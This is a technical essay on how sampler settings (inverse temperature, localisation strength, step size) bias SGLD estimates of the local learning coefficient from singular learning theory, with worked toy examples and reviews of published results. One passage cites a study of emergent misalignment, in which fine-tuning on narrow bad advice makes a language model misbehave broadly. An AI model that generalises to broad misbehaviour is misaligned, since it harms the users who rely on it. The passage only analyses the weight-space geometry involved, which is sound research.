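# Sampler bias in estimates of the local learning coefficient: error or information about scale?

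## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated by sampling

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how degenerate a neural network's loss landscape is around its trained weights. Roughly, it adds up the directions in weight space along which the loss rises. A direction where the loss rises like a parabola contributes one half, a flatter direction contributes less, and a direction where the loss is constant contributes nothing. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour.

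No one can calculate λ exactly for a network used in practice, so researchers estimate it. They randomly perturb the trained weights, keep them near their starting values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimate depends on the settings of the random process as well as on the network.

### Volume near a minimum

Let w be the list of all d weights in a network and L(w) its loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. The loss landscape is the surface L forms over the d-dimensional space of weights, and training moves w downhill on it until w settles near a low point w*. For a small tolerance t, V(t) is the volume of the region around w* where the loss is within t of L(w*). This volume shrinks as t goes to zero, and the exponent λ sets how fast.

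For a model with one weight and loss L(w) = w², the loss is at most t when |w| ≤ √t. This interval has length 2t^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If L(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Reducing t by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the interval a hundredfold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴. With d weights and a minimum that curves upwards in every direction, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes each scale as √t, so V(t) ∝ t^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Sharper curvature makes the ellipsoid smaller but does not change the exponent.

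The minimum of w⁴ is degenerate. Its curvature, the second derivative of the loss, is zero there, so a quadratic approximation fails and predicts an infinite interval. Trained networks have many such directions. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) notes that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, generally has many zero eigenvalues in practice, often a majority. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each zero eigenvalue, which makes the predicted volume finite but still relies on a quadratic approximation that doesn't hold. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several sources of degeneracy. One simple case is a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, because its incoming weights can then take any value without changing the loss.

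Flat directions can also cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes the loss a²b², with two weights a and b between −1 and 1. This loss is zero along both axes, and the region below t is a thin cross with area 4√t(1 + ½ log(1/t)). The exponent is 1/2, where a nondegenerate minimum with two weights would give 1, and a logarithm has appeared. The general law has the same shape:

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1) as t → 0

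Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number, equal to 1 for w² and w⁴ and to 2 for a²b². Singular learning theory originally applied this law to the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a small ball around a single minimum, which makes λ local. The paper also interprets λ in terms of bits. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance means that specifying the weights takes λ more bits.

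People estimate λ because in Bayesian learning it replaces half the parameter count as the measure of a model's complexity, and the expected error on fresh data falls as λ/n with n training examples. They also track the estimate during training. Levine describes it jumping at discrete moments, as the network moves into a region with different degeneracy and new internal structure forms.

Exact values of λ are known for few models, because calculating one by hand requires a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates from algebraic geometry that turns the loss into a simple product of powers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finishes for any polynomial in two variables, and a formula exists for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices without nonlinearities. For nearly all other models,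 λ has to be estimated by sampling.

### From a volume to an average loss

Measuring a volume directly in millions of dimensions is hopeless. The way round it is to draw random weights from a distribution that favours low loss, and to infer the volume law from how high their loss typically sits. The distribution is the tempered posterior:

p(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−nβ L_n(w))

L_n is the loss on the n training examples (strictly, the average negative log-likelihood), φ is a prior over weights, and β is the inverse temperature. The product nβ is the effective inverse temperature, and larger values confine the samples to lower loss. The estimator is then

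λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

where E is the average over the tempered posterior. In words, it is the average rise in loss above the trained weights, multiplied by nβ.

It may seem odd that an average loss should reveal an exponent, but the calculation is short. Suppose the prior is flat near w* and V(t) = c·t^λ. The amount of weight space with excess loss close to t is then proportional to the derivative of V, which is t^(λ−1) up to a constant, and the tempered posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβt). So the average excess loss is

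∫ t^λ e^(−nβt) dt ÷ ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt) dt = λ/(nβ)

and multiplying by nβ leaves λ. The constant c cancels, and with it the curvature. The case w² makes an easy check: the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), the average of w² is therefore 1/(2nβ), and the estimator returns 1/2 at any temperature. For w⁴ it returns 1/4, again at any temperature. These losses are unusual in having the same shape at every scale. A real landscape can look quadratic from far away and flat close up, or the reverse, and then nβ affects the answer.

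### Watanabe's theorem and its conditions

The short calculation leaves out noise in the loss. The law for V(t) concerns the population loss L, the average over all possible data, but a sampler can only use L_n, which differs from L by random noise. Near the minimum, where the samples concentrate, this noise can be as large as the rise in loss that the samples are meant to measure.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that a suitable temperature takes care of this. Set β = β₀/log n for a constant β₀ > 0. Rearranged for the estimator, the theorem reads

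λ̂ = λ + U_n √(λβ₀ / (2 log n)) + O(1/log n)

where U_n is a random quantity with mean zero that depends on the dataset. Both corrections vanish as n grows, so λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased.

These errors vanish slowly because they depend on log n, which is only about 13.8 for a million examples. If the model can represent the true distribution, the variance of U_n stays below 1, so for β₀ = 1 and λ = 1/2 the dataset noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.13, or about a quarter of λ. When λ = 1,000, the same bound is about 6, or 0.6 per cent of λ. Big networks have large coefficients, so this error matters less for them than the toy examples suggest.

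The theorem also has conditions. In the local form that Hitchcock and Hoogland state, w* must be a true local minimum of the population loss, and no equally good point in the neighbourhood may be more degenerate. The prior must have compact support, meaning that samples cannot leave a bounded region around w*, and the number of examples must be large. Other technical requirements include that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights and that its variance is limited near the optimum. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the variance condition is reasonable for real data.

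In practice, several of these assumptions fail at once. Training often stops somewhere other than a minimum. When it does reach one, it is a minimum of L_n, so the same data are used both to choose w* and to measure the loss landscape around it. Lau and colleagues accept that reusing the data loses something, but they saw no harm from it in their experiments.

Lau and colleagues also replace the compact region, because a hard boundary in weight space is awkward to enforce. They use a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, φ(w) ∝ exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), where the localisation strength γ acts as the stiffness of a spring. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the same prior, written with a variance σ² = 1/γ. The Gaussian is nonzero everywhere, so the theorem no longer applies as stated. Lau and colleagues show that the average under this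 prior recovers some coefficient belonging to the Gaussian version of the problem. They conjecture that this coefficient equals λ under suitable conditions on γ. Their experiments agree with the conjecture, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

### The SGLD update

The estimator does not dictate how to compute the average. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard method in Bayesian statistics. Traditional samplers like it need gradients over the entire dataset, which is too expensive for large networks. The usual choice there is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. One step changes the weights by

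Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + N(0, ε)

The term −nβ∇L_m(w) is an ordinary gradient step on a minibatch of m examples, scaled up by nβ, and it pushes the weights towards lower loss. The term γ(w* − w) is the spring, which pulls the weights back to where they started. N(0, ε) adds independent Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight, and without it the process would just be further training. The step size ε sets both the factor ε/2 in front of the bracket and the noise variance ε. With the full gradient and infinitesimally small steps, this exact ratio makes the tempered posterior the stationary distribution, which is the distribution the process settles into over a long run.

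A run starts at w* and repeats the update thousands of times, producing a sequence of weights called a chain. At each step the code records the minibatch loss, which it has already computed to get the gradient. The user then discards an early stretch of the chain, called the burn-in, and averages the recorded losses over the rest. Subtracting the loss at w* from this average and multiplying the difference by nβ gives the estimate.

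So the user must choose seven numbers. The table compares the values Hitchcock and Hoogland chose for deep linear networks with those used in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) for a transformer, sampled either whole or one component at a time.

| Setting | What it controls | Deep linear networks, up to 100 million weights | Transformer, from one attention head to the full model |
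|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Size of each update and variance of the noise | Varied on purpose, to compare samplers | 2.5×10⁻⁵ (one head) down to 5×10⁻⁶ (full model) |
| Effective inverse temperature nβ | Pull towards low loss | About 72,000 | 1.77 |
| Localisation strength γ | Pull towards w* | 1 | 0.012 (one head) up to 0.1 (full model) |
| Batch size m | Noise in the gradient | 500 | 8 |
| Chain length | Total number of updates | 50,000 | 160 to 210 |
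| Burn-in | Early updates to set aside | First 45,000 | First 100 to 150 |
| Number of chains | Independent repeats | 1 | 2 |

These procedures differ greatly. The value 72,000 follows from setting β = 1/log n for a million examples. The value 1.77 cannot come from that formula with any dataset, since n/log n never falls below 2.7, so nβ is a free setting there. The burn-in is also treated differently. In the transformer runs, the reported statistic averages all the updates, including the nominal burn-in, so it includes the chain's initial climb away from w*.

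Other work falls in between. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives typical ranges of 4 to 8 chains, 200 to 1,000 draws per chain and a burn-in of 100 to 500 steps. Lau and colleagues cut ε from 5×10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁸ as their deep linear networks grew from a thousand weights to ten million, because larger networks needed smaller steps for numerical stability. They lengthened the chains from 10,000 to 50,000 steps to compensate. Some researchers replace plain SGLD with a preconditioned sampler, which rescales the steps separately for each weight.

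### Four quantities under one name

Papers tend to call the output of this procedure "the LLC", but that name could refer to at least four different numbers. Much of the confusion about sampler bias comes from not distinguishing them.

1. **The true coefficient, λ.** This is the exponent in the volume law. It depends on the population loss around w* and on no sampler setting at all.
2. **The exact posterior average, λ_post.** This is what the estimator would return, at the chosen nβ and γ and on the dataset at hand, if someone could compute the average perfectly.
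3. **The stationary average, λ_stat.** An SGLD chain with a fixed step size and minibatch gradients has its own stationary distribution, which differs from the tempered posterior. λ_stat is the estimate an endless chain would give.
4. **The run average, λ_run.** This is the number on the screen, from chains of finite length that all started at w*.

The total error splits accordingly:

λ_run − λ = (λ_post − λ) + (λ_stat − λ_post) + (λ_run − λ_stat)

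The difference λ_post − λ exists even with a perfect sampler, because λ is a limit and any real nβ and γ are finite. It can shrink slowly as the number of examples grows. For the population loss a²b², with no spring, no data noise and nβ set to 72,000 (the value for a million examples), the exact average gives 0.42, while the true coefficient is 0.5. The logarithm in the volume law causes the shortfall, and even a trillion examples would only raise the result to 0.46.

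The difference λ_stat − λ_post comes from the step size and the minibatches. Steps of finite length overshoot, and minibatch gradients add noise on top of the noise that SGLD injects deliberately. Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a proof that the discretised process diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. They show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient can already grow this fast with two layers. Strictly, a chain on such a landscape may therefore have no stationary distribution, which is a problem for the definition of λ_stat.

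How much this matters depends on how far the chain would have to stray. For the loss w⁴ with nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, steps overshoot further and further once |w| passes about 12, while typical samples have |w| around 0.04. In any realistic run, a chain that far inside the safe region will behave as though it had a stationary distribution, and λ_stat is best understood in that sense. For Hitchcock and Hoogland, what determines this effective region in practice is a central open issue.

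The remaining term, λ_run − λ_stat, is the effect of stopping early. Part of it is random scatter, which averages out over more chains. The rest is systematic. Every chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the excess loss takes time to rise to its typical level, so a short chain tends to give a low estimate. Adding chains of the same length doesn't remove this bias, and their estimates may agree closely even though they are all low.

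These errors can have opposite signs. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a step tends to raise the estimate and too short a chain tends to lower it. A run with both faults can therefore give the right value by accident, which is a reason to examine each difference separately before trusting the total.

All three differences can reasonably be treated as defects. Hoogland and van Wingerden list the estimate's dependence on γ, the step size and the number of samples among its engineering limitations, since the true coefficient depends on none of them, though they care less about unbiasedness than about whether the estimates rank models correctly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* kept one trained model fixed and varied only the sampler. The estimated LLC followed a log-linear relationship with γ across several step sizes, which the paper interprets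 as consistent with theory because a smaller γ lets the sampler reach a larger volume of weights. If that is right, changing γ changes which part of the landscape the estimate describes, and the dependence on γ is itself a measurement. This leaves open whether the gaps between λ and the sampled estimate are only errors or whether some of them carry usable information about the network.

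## How temperature and localisation set the scale being measured

Even the exact posterior average λ_post, which a perfect sampler would return, depends on two settings. The effective inverse temperature nβ determines how far above the minimum the samples' loss rises, and the localisation strength γ determines how far the samples can move from the trained weights w*. Together, these settings determine which part of the loss landscape the estimate describes.

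### One weight, two exponents

Take a single weight, no spring (γ = 0) and the population loss

L(w) = 0.01w² + w⁴

The curvature at zero is 0.02, which is small but positive, so the true coefficient is λ = 1/2. Beyond |w| = 0.1, though, the w⁴ term is the larger one, and from there the landscape looks like the degenerate minimum with λ = 1/4. The exact posterior averages are:

| nβ | Typical distance of samples from zero | Average excess loss | Estimate |
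|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.0027 | 0.27 |
| 10⁴ | 0.048 | 0.000037 | 0.37 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0070 | 0.00000049 | 0.49 |
| 10⁸ | 0.00071 | 0.000000005 | 0.50 |

These numbers contain no sampling error. The estimate at nβ = 10 misses λ by almost half, but it accurately describes the basin at that loss tolerance. Halving the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.015 shrinks the low-loss interval by 16 per cent, as it would for w⁴, whereas the interval for a purely quadratic loss would shrink by 29 per cent.

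The crossover happens around nβ = 10⁴, because each term equals 10⁻⁴ at |w| = 0.1 and samples have an excess loss of roughly 1/(nβ). The estimate can also fall as nβ rises. For L = w⁴/(w² + 0.01), which is quartic close to zero and quadratic further out, it falls from 1/2 towards 1/4.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this scale dependence part of the definition. They drop the limit t → 0 and define a learning coefficient at a finite loss scale ε:

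λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε

Their toy example is c²w² + w⁴ with small c, which gives 1/4 for ε well above c⁴ and 1/2 for ε well below it. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal where each is c⁴.) They want a finite scale because training stops before a network has settled on a clean algorithm. They regard the result as a core algorithm plus noise, and want to count the weight settings that implement nearly the same function. A tolerance about as large as the noise does this, while the limit ε → 0 would count only exact degeneracies. They say that how to choose ε is an open problem, but suggest using the variance between seeds when several models are trained on one task from different random seeds.

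The sampling estimator returns a blurred version of λ(ε). With a flat prior, integration by parts gives

λ̂(nβ) = ∫ λ(t) V(t) e^(−nβt) dt ÷ ∫ V(t) e^(−nβt) dt

so the estimate is a weighted average of the finite-scale coefficient, and the weight peaks near t = λ/(nβ). Anyone who samples at a finite nβ is therefore measuring something well defined. It equals the LLC only if λ(t) has already stopped changing at that tolerance.

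### The spring against the curvature

With γ above zero, the Gaussian prior keeps each weight within about 1/√γ of its trained value. For quadratic directions the effect has a simple formula. If the loss rises as ½hw² along some direction, the tempered posterior there is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), because the loss supplies a stiffness of nβh and the spring adds γ. The average rise in loss is ½h times that variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

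λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ)

Each of these directions should contribute ½, but does so only if nβh is much larger than γ. A direction with curvature h = γ/nβ contributes ¼, and one with lower curvature contributes less.

This threshold varies greatly between published experiments. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give nβ = 10 and γ = 300 as settings for recent work on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. These settings put the threshold at a curvature of 30. The table compares this threshold with those from other settings, including Hitchcock and Hoogland's for deep linear networks.

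| Experiment | nβ | γ | Threshold γ/nβ | Share counted of a direction with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 30 | 3% |
| Small quadratic networks (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*) | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 86% |
| Full transformer (*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*) | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 95% |
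| Deep linear networks (Hitchcock and Hoogland) | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | over 99.9% |

Curvatures also differ between networks, so the important directions may have curvatures below even a low threshold. But the Pythia settings are far from the others.

For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ at nβ = 10, raising the localisation strength γ from 0 to 300 cuts the exact average from 0.26 to 0.0007. Each term supplies half of that, and either would give about 0.0003 on its own, although the true coefficients are 1/2 for 0.01w² and 1/4 for w⁴. At these settings, the contributions of the quadratic and degenerate directions are therefore indistinguishable.

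When the localising spring outweighs the curvature in every direction, the loss barely affects where the samples go. The estimate is then nβ times the average rise in loss over a Gaussian cloud of width 1/√γ, which is 0.058 per weight for γ = 300. For quadratic directions, this equals nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. It is a valid measure of sharpness at a fixed distance, but it no longer reflects the exponent, and it grows in proportion to nβ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports this linear growth when sampling within a small radius, and explains that "the posterior is still the prior".

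*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a log-linear trend in γ, with estimates for the same network differing by orders of magnitude. The larger volume that the sampler can reach probably does not fully explain this trend, because a constant factor in the volume cancels out of the estimator.

In the localisation formula, changing γ has almost no effect on the estimate while γ is far below nβh for every direction that matters. Once γ is far above nβh for all of them, the estimate is proportional to 1/γ, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. In between, the trend depends on how the curvatures h are distributed. If each tenfold range of h holds the same number of directions, each tenfold increase in γ lowers the estimate by the same amount. The estimates varied over orders of magnitude, which suggests that the localisation term outweighed most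 of the curvature at the larger values of γ, though these were SGLD runs and sampler error may have contributed.

Either way, the paper's advice is sound. It recommends keeping the sampler settings constant across any comparison, and it treats absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that the estimator sets. It also warns that γ changes the target distribution and recommends raising nβ rather than adding a localisation term, though its main experiments use γ = 5.

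### Fine detail in the data

Some of the fine structure of a language model's loss landscape comes from rare patterns in text. Chen and Murfet set out to prove that LLC estimates cannot detect patterns below a certain strength, and that nβ helps set that threshold.

Chen and Murfet start from the true probabilities q(y|x) that a sequence y of tokens (words or pieces of words) follows a context x. They write these probabilities as a matrix and use its singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns, which they call modes. Each mode links a weighted set of contexts to a weighted set of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

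The simplest mode is an "absolute bigram", where y always follows x and never follows anything else. Its singular value is √q(x), so if x occurs once in 10,000 contexts, the singular value is 0.01. Chen and Murfet found looser versions in the Pile, a large collection of text, including a mode in which "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" all predict "to", and another that predicts closing brackets.

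Chen and Murfet rank the modes by strength and discard those beyond a cutoff χ. The sum of the remaining modes may contain negative values, so they take the closest probability distribution that those modes can express, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is the truncated distribution q^(χ). A model with weights w has loss L(w) on the true distribution and L^(χ)(w) on the truncated one.

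The theorem needs the model to be insensitive to the discarded modes in two ways, throughout a region that contains the whole chain:

- Gradient-insensitivity: ‖∇L(w) − ∇L^(χ)(w)‖ < A
- Log-probability-insensitivity: |L(w) − L^(χ)(w)| < B

Chen and Murfet sum up the gradient condition as "can't learn". A network with limited capacity has no useful gradient towards rare patterns it cannot store, and networks tend to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. For the condition on the loss, they offer only a plausibility argument, in which they treat every discarded mode as an absolute bigram and assume that text carries at least one bit of information per token. Under those assumptions, the condition is mild for next-token prediction once contexts are longer than about 33 tokens.

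The proof compares two SGLD chains that start at the same point and receive the same injected noise. One follows gradients from the true data and the other from the truncated data. At each step the difference in gradients can push the chains apart by at most εnβA/2, where ε is the step size. The spring pulls them together, shrinking the gap by a fraction εγ/2. The curvature of the loss may widen the gap again, by a fraction of at most εnβM/2, where M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient (the largest curvature in the region, counting negative curvature by its size). If γ is greater than nβM, the spring wins and the gap can never exceed A/(γ/nβ − M). With Q as the steepest slope of the loss, the two estimates then satisfy

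|λ̂ − λ̂^(χ)| < nβQA/(γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

with high probability, for a constant step size, enough data, and small slack terms left out.

Suppose nβ = 10, γ = 300 and M = 20. Chen and Murfet consider Q < 10 reasonable, based on gradient norms from training runs of language models with 7 and 70 billion weights. With Q = 10, the bound is 10A + 20B, so A = 0.05 and B = 0.025 would keep the two estimates within 1 of each other.

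Since nβ multiplies both terms, keeping the same bound at a higher nβ requires smaller A and B, which is only possible by discarding fewer modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature controls resolution, with rarer patterns counting towards the estimate as nβ rises. They add that weights that are not at a minimum of the true loss might still be close to a minimum of the truncated loss.

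The theorem supports this idea less firmly than it appears to. It assumes that each minibatch is large enough for its gradient to be close to the population gradient everywhere in the region. SGLD is meant to avoid the need for such large batches, and Chen and Murfet acknowledge the weakness. They argue that the minibatch noise should average out over many steps, but the proof does not use this. It allows a failure probability δ at each step and multiplies it by T(T+1)/2 for a chain of T steps. For the 100-step Pythia chains, δ must be below about 1 in 500,000 for the bound to hold with 99 per cent probability.

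The condition M < γ/nβ is a more serious limitation. It puts the largest curvature below the localisation threshold, so every quadratic direction contributes less than ¼ to the estimate. The theorem therefore covers only the regime where localisation outweighs curvature in every direction and the estimate mostly measures sharpness. It does not cover estimates close to ½ per quadratic direction.

For the Pythia settings the condition is M < 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers. The nearest figure they cite is a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 150, for an image-recognition network with 270,000 weights. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120. The estimate would also then include less than 1 per cent of a direction with h = 1, instead of 3 per cent.

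The same condition restricts how far one can increase the resolution. Doubling nβ to 20 at γ = 300 lowers the limit on M to 15. Raising γ in proportion restores the limit, but the contribution of the quadratic directions would then be the same as before the doubling, because the localisation formula depends only on the ratio γ/nβ.

The condition may well be stricter than the result needs. The proof assumes the worst case, in which curvature always drives the chains apart, but positive curvature draws them together. A proof that used this would, with small enough steps, need the spring to overcome only the most negative curvature in the region, which could be modest near a trained minimum. Even so, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the difference between two estimates. Because this limit rises with nβ, it allows the estimate to pick up rarer patterns, but it doesn't show that the estimate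 does so. Chen and Murfet note that researchers working on transformers had varied β mainly to find workable settings.

### Sweeping the temperature

Dmitry Vaintrob, whom Chen and Murfet credit with stressing the importance of temperature for interpretability, proposes measuring the estimate over a wide range of temperatures and treating the resulting curve as a spectrum. The essay *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning* gives the theory behind this proposal, modelling a network as a collection of circuits that each add their own evidence to a prediction. A circuit's efficiency is the amount by which it reduces the logarithm of the error, divided by its complexity.

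Complexity here means the negative log probability that a random program performs the task to a given accuracy. For a network with random weights, this is −log V(ε), up to a constant. The essay's learning coefficient at a given precision is the extra complexity needed per unit reduction in log error. This equals the λ(ε) of Bushnaq and colleagues, apart from small logarithmic terms, and is also one over the efficiency of the circuits that become relevant at that precision.

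Suppose a network has two circuits. One reduces log error by 3 and has a complexity of 6, so its coefficient is 6/3 = 2. The other reduces log error by 2 and has a complexity of 10, so its coefficient is 5. As the temperature rises from near zero, noise destroys the less efficient circuit first. λ(t) should therefore stay near 5 over a sevenfold range of temperature (a length of 2 on a natural-log scale), then drop and stay near 2 over a twentyfold range (a length of 3). The height of each plateau gives the efficiency, and its length gives the total reduction in log error from all circuits at that efficiency.

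In this picture, the usual choice β = 1/log n sets the temperature just above the point where memorised examples matter. A conventional estimate would then capture only the least efficient circuits beyond memorisation. Vaintrob expects clean plateaus only for simple or toy algorithms. A companion essay, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, gives predictions for the simplified cartoon and describes how they become more complicated in reality.

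A commenter on the proposal objected that changing the temperature cannot change the LLC, because the tempered posterior contains the loss only through the product nβL, so a change in temperature is equivalent to multiplying the loss by a constant. The objection is correct about λ, since multiplying L by a constant stretches the loss axis of V(t) without changing the exponent.

Rescaling the loss changes the finite-temperature estimate but not the true coefficient λ. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, λ is 1/2 and the estimate at nβ = 10 is 0.26. Multiplying this loss by 1,000 raises the estimate to 0.37, exactly what the original loss gives at nβ = 10⁴. Vaintrob's λ(t) is this finite-temperature quantity, and it reaches λ only in the limit of zero temperature.

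The spread of the loss carries related information. Differentiating the average loss with respect to nβ gives minus its variance, which leads to

(nβ)² Var(L) = λ̂ − dλ̂/d log(nβ)

On a plateau the two sides reduce to λ̂, and during a transition they differ from it. In the one-weight example at nβ = 10⁴, the average loss gives 0.37 and the variance gives 0.33, so a single temperature is enough to show that the estimate is still rising. This requires the loss on the full dataset, because minibatch losses add scatter. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) builds a general framework on identities of this kind, which link the temperature derivative of any posterior average to a covariance. It reports behaviour resembling phase transitions in Gaussian mixtures, reduced-rank regression and overparameterised networks as the temperature changes.

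A step in λ(t) shows that the landscape changes shape at some loss scale, but not that a circuit causes the change. The loss 0.01w² + w⁴ has one weight and no circuit, yet it produces a step.

The spring can also create steps in the estimate by itself. Take two quadratic directions with curvatures 30 and 0.3. With no spring, the estimate is 1 at every temperature. With γ = 300, it rises in two stages as nβ increases, around nβ = 10 and nβ = 1,000, with a shelf near 0.5 between them. This looks just like an efficiency spectrum, but it comes only from the two curvatures and the fixed γ. Raising γ in proportion to nβ during the sweep would remove this artefact, because the contribution of every quadratic direction would then stay constant. Any remaining change would have another source.

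### Extrapolating the scale dependence away

Several temperatures can also serve the opposite purpose. If the aim is λ itself, the variation with nβ is a bias to remove. The estimation appendix of *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives its leading form from the logarithm in the volume law:

λ̂(nβ) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ)

where m is the multiplicity. The recipe is to estimate at several temperatures, plot the results against 1/log(nβ), fit a straight line and take the intercept, which corresponds to infinite nβ.

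This works fairly well when the logarithm is the real cause. For a²b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the exact averages at nβ = 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁵ are 0.387, 0.411 and 0.426. The fitted intercept is 0.48, which has an error of under 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the best single temperature.

The extrapolation fails when the landscape changes shape at a finer scale than any of the temperatures reach. Applied to 0.01w² + w⁴ at nβ = 10, 100 and 1,000, it gives an intercept of 0.31. All three temperatures lie on the coarse side of the crossover, so a straight line through them barely reflects the quadratic term. The extrapolation assumes that λ(t) has already settled apart from its logarithmic correction, but someone sweeping temperature for a spectrum hopes to see λ(t) change.

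It also does not correct for the spring. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with about 14 billion weights. Nadaf studies why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave broadly, and examines whether the loss is degenerate along eight directions in weight space that such fine-tuning uses. The loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, so the original weights are an exact minimum.

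Nadaf first moved the weights along each direction and measured how fast this loss rose. It rose as the distance to the power 2.001, and the exponent for every direction was within 5 per cent of 2. The loss is therefore quadratic in all eight directions, so the coefficient for this slice of weight space should be 4. The sampler's estimate, extrapolated from three temperatures, was 0.00057. Nadaf attributes the gap to the spring, which outweighed the very small curvature in these directions. The chains were also only 50 steps long, which may have lowered the estimate further.

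This was not apparent from the fit. Its slope implied a multiplicity of 1.0012, very close to the correct value of 1, but estimates that are all close to zero produce a slope close to zero whatever the landscape. The three estimates ranged from 0.00005 to 0.00034, so the intercept lies above all of them.

A comparison between sets of directions was more reliable. The estimate for the fine-tuning directions was 9.9 times that for a matched random set, while their summed curvature was 6.9 times as large. When the spring dominates, the localisation formula predicts that these ratios agree if both estimates use the same settings, but Nadaf extrapolated one estimate over three temperatures and took the other at a single temperature. Nadaf uses the ratio only as supporting evidence that the fine-tuning directions are unusually stiff, and relies on the measured power of 2 to rule out degeneracy.

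## What a finite step size does to the estimate

The choice of nβ and γ fixes the exact posterior average, but even an infinitely long chain does not return that average if its steps are finite. We can isolate this effect by assuming an infinitely long chain in which every step uses the gradient on the full dataset. SGLD then becomes the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, called "unadjusted" because it does not correct the error from each step. The remaining part of λ_stat − λ_post comes from the step size ε alone.

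### A single quadratic direction

Take a direction in which the loss rises as ½hw², with w measured from the trained weight. The total stiffness, from the loss and the spring together, is κ = nβh + γ. One step of the chain is

w′ = (1 − εκ/2)·w + √ε·η

where η is a standard Gaussian random number. The step multiplies the old position by 1 − εκ/2 and adds fresh noise, so it turns a variance v into (1 − εκ/2)²v + ε. In a stationary chain the variance is the same before and after a step. Solving for it gives

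v = 1/(κ(1 − εκ/4))

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derive the same formula for a Gaussian model. The exact posterior variance is 1/κ, so the finite step inflates it by a factor of 1/(1 − εκ/4). The average rise in loss is ½h times the variance, and the direction therefore contributes

½ · (nβh/κ) · 1/(1 − εκ/4)

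to the LLC estimate. The factor nβh/κ is the localisation effect. The last factor comes from the step size. It raises the contribution and depends only on the product εκ.

| εκ | Multiplier on the old position | Variance relative to the exact value | Contribution when γ is negligible (correct value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

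At εκ = 2 the gradient step lands exactly on the minimum from any starting point, so each sample is the minimum plus fresh noise of variance ε. Above 2 the chain overshoots the minimum and tends to alternate between its two sides. Vollmer and colleagues place their stability limit at 2, but the variance stays finite until εκ reaches 4. At 4 and above, each gradient step leaves the chain at least as far from the minimum as before, and the variance grows without limit.

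Checking the chain's average position does not reveal this error. Vollmer and colleagues show that the average is correct at every stable step size, so the error appears only in the spread, which the LLC estimator uses.

Since plain SGLD uses the same ε in every direction, the overcount depends on stiffness. Flat directions are almost unaffected, but stiff ones can dominate the total. Suppose a network has 1,000 quadratic directions, of which 990 have εκ = 0.01 and 10 have εκ = 3.9. The correct total is 500. The 990 directions contribute 496, which is nearly right, but the other 10 contribute 20 each, so the estimate comes to 696, which is 39 per cent too high.

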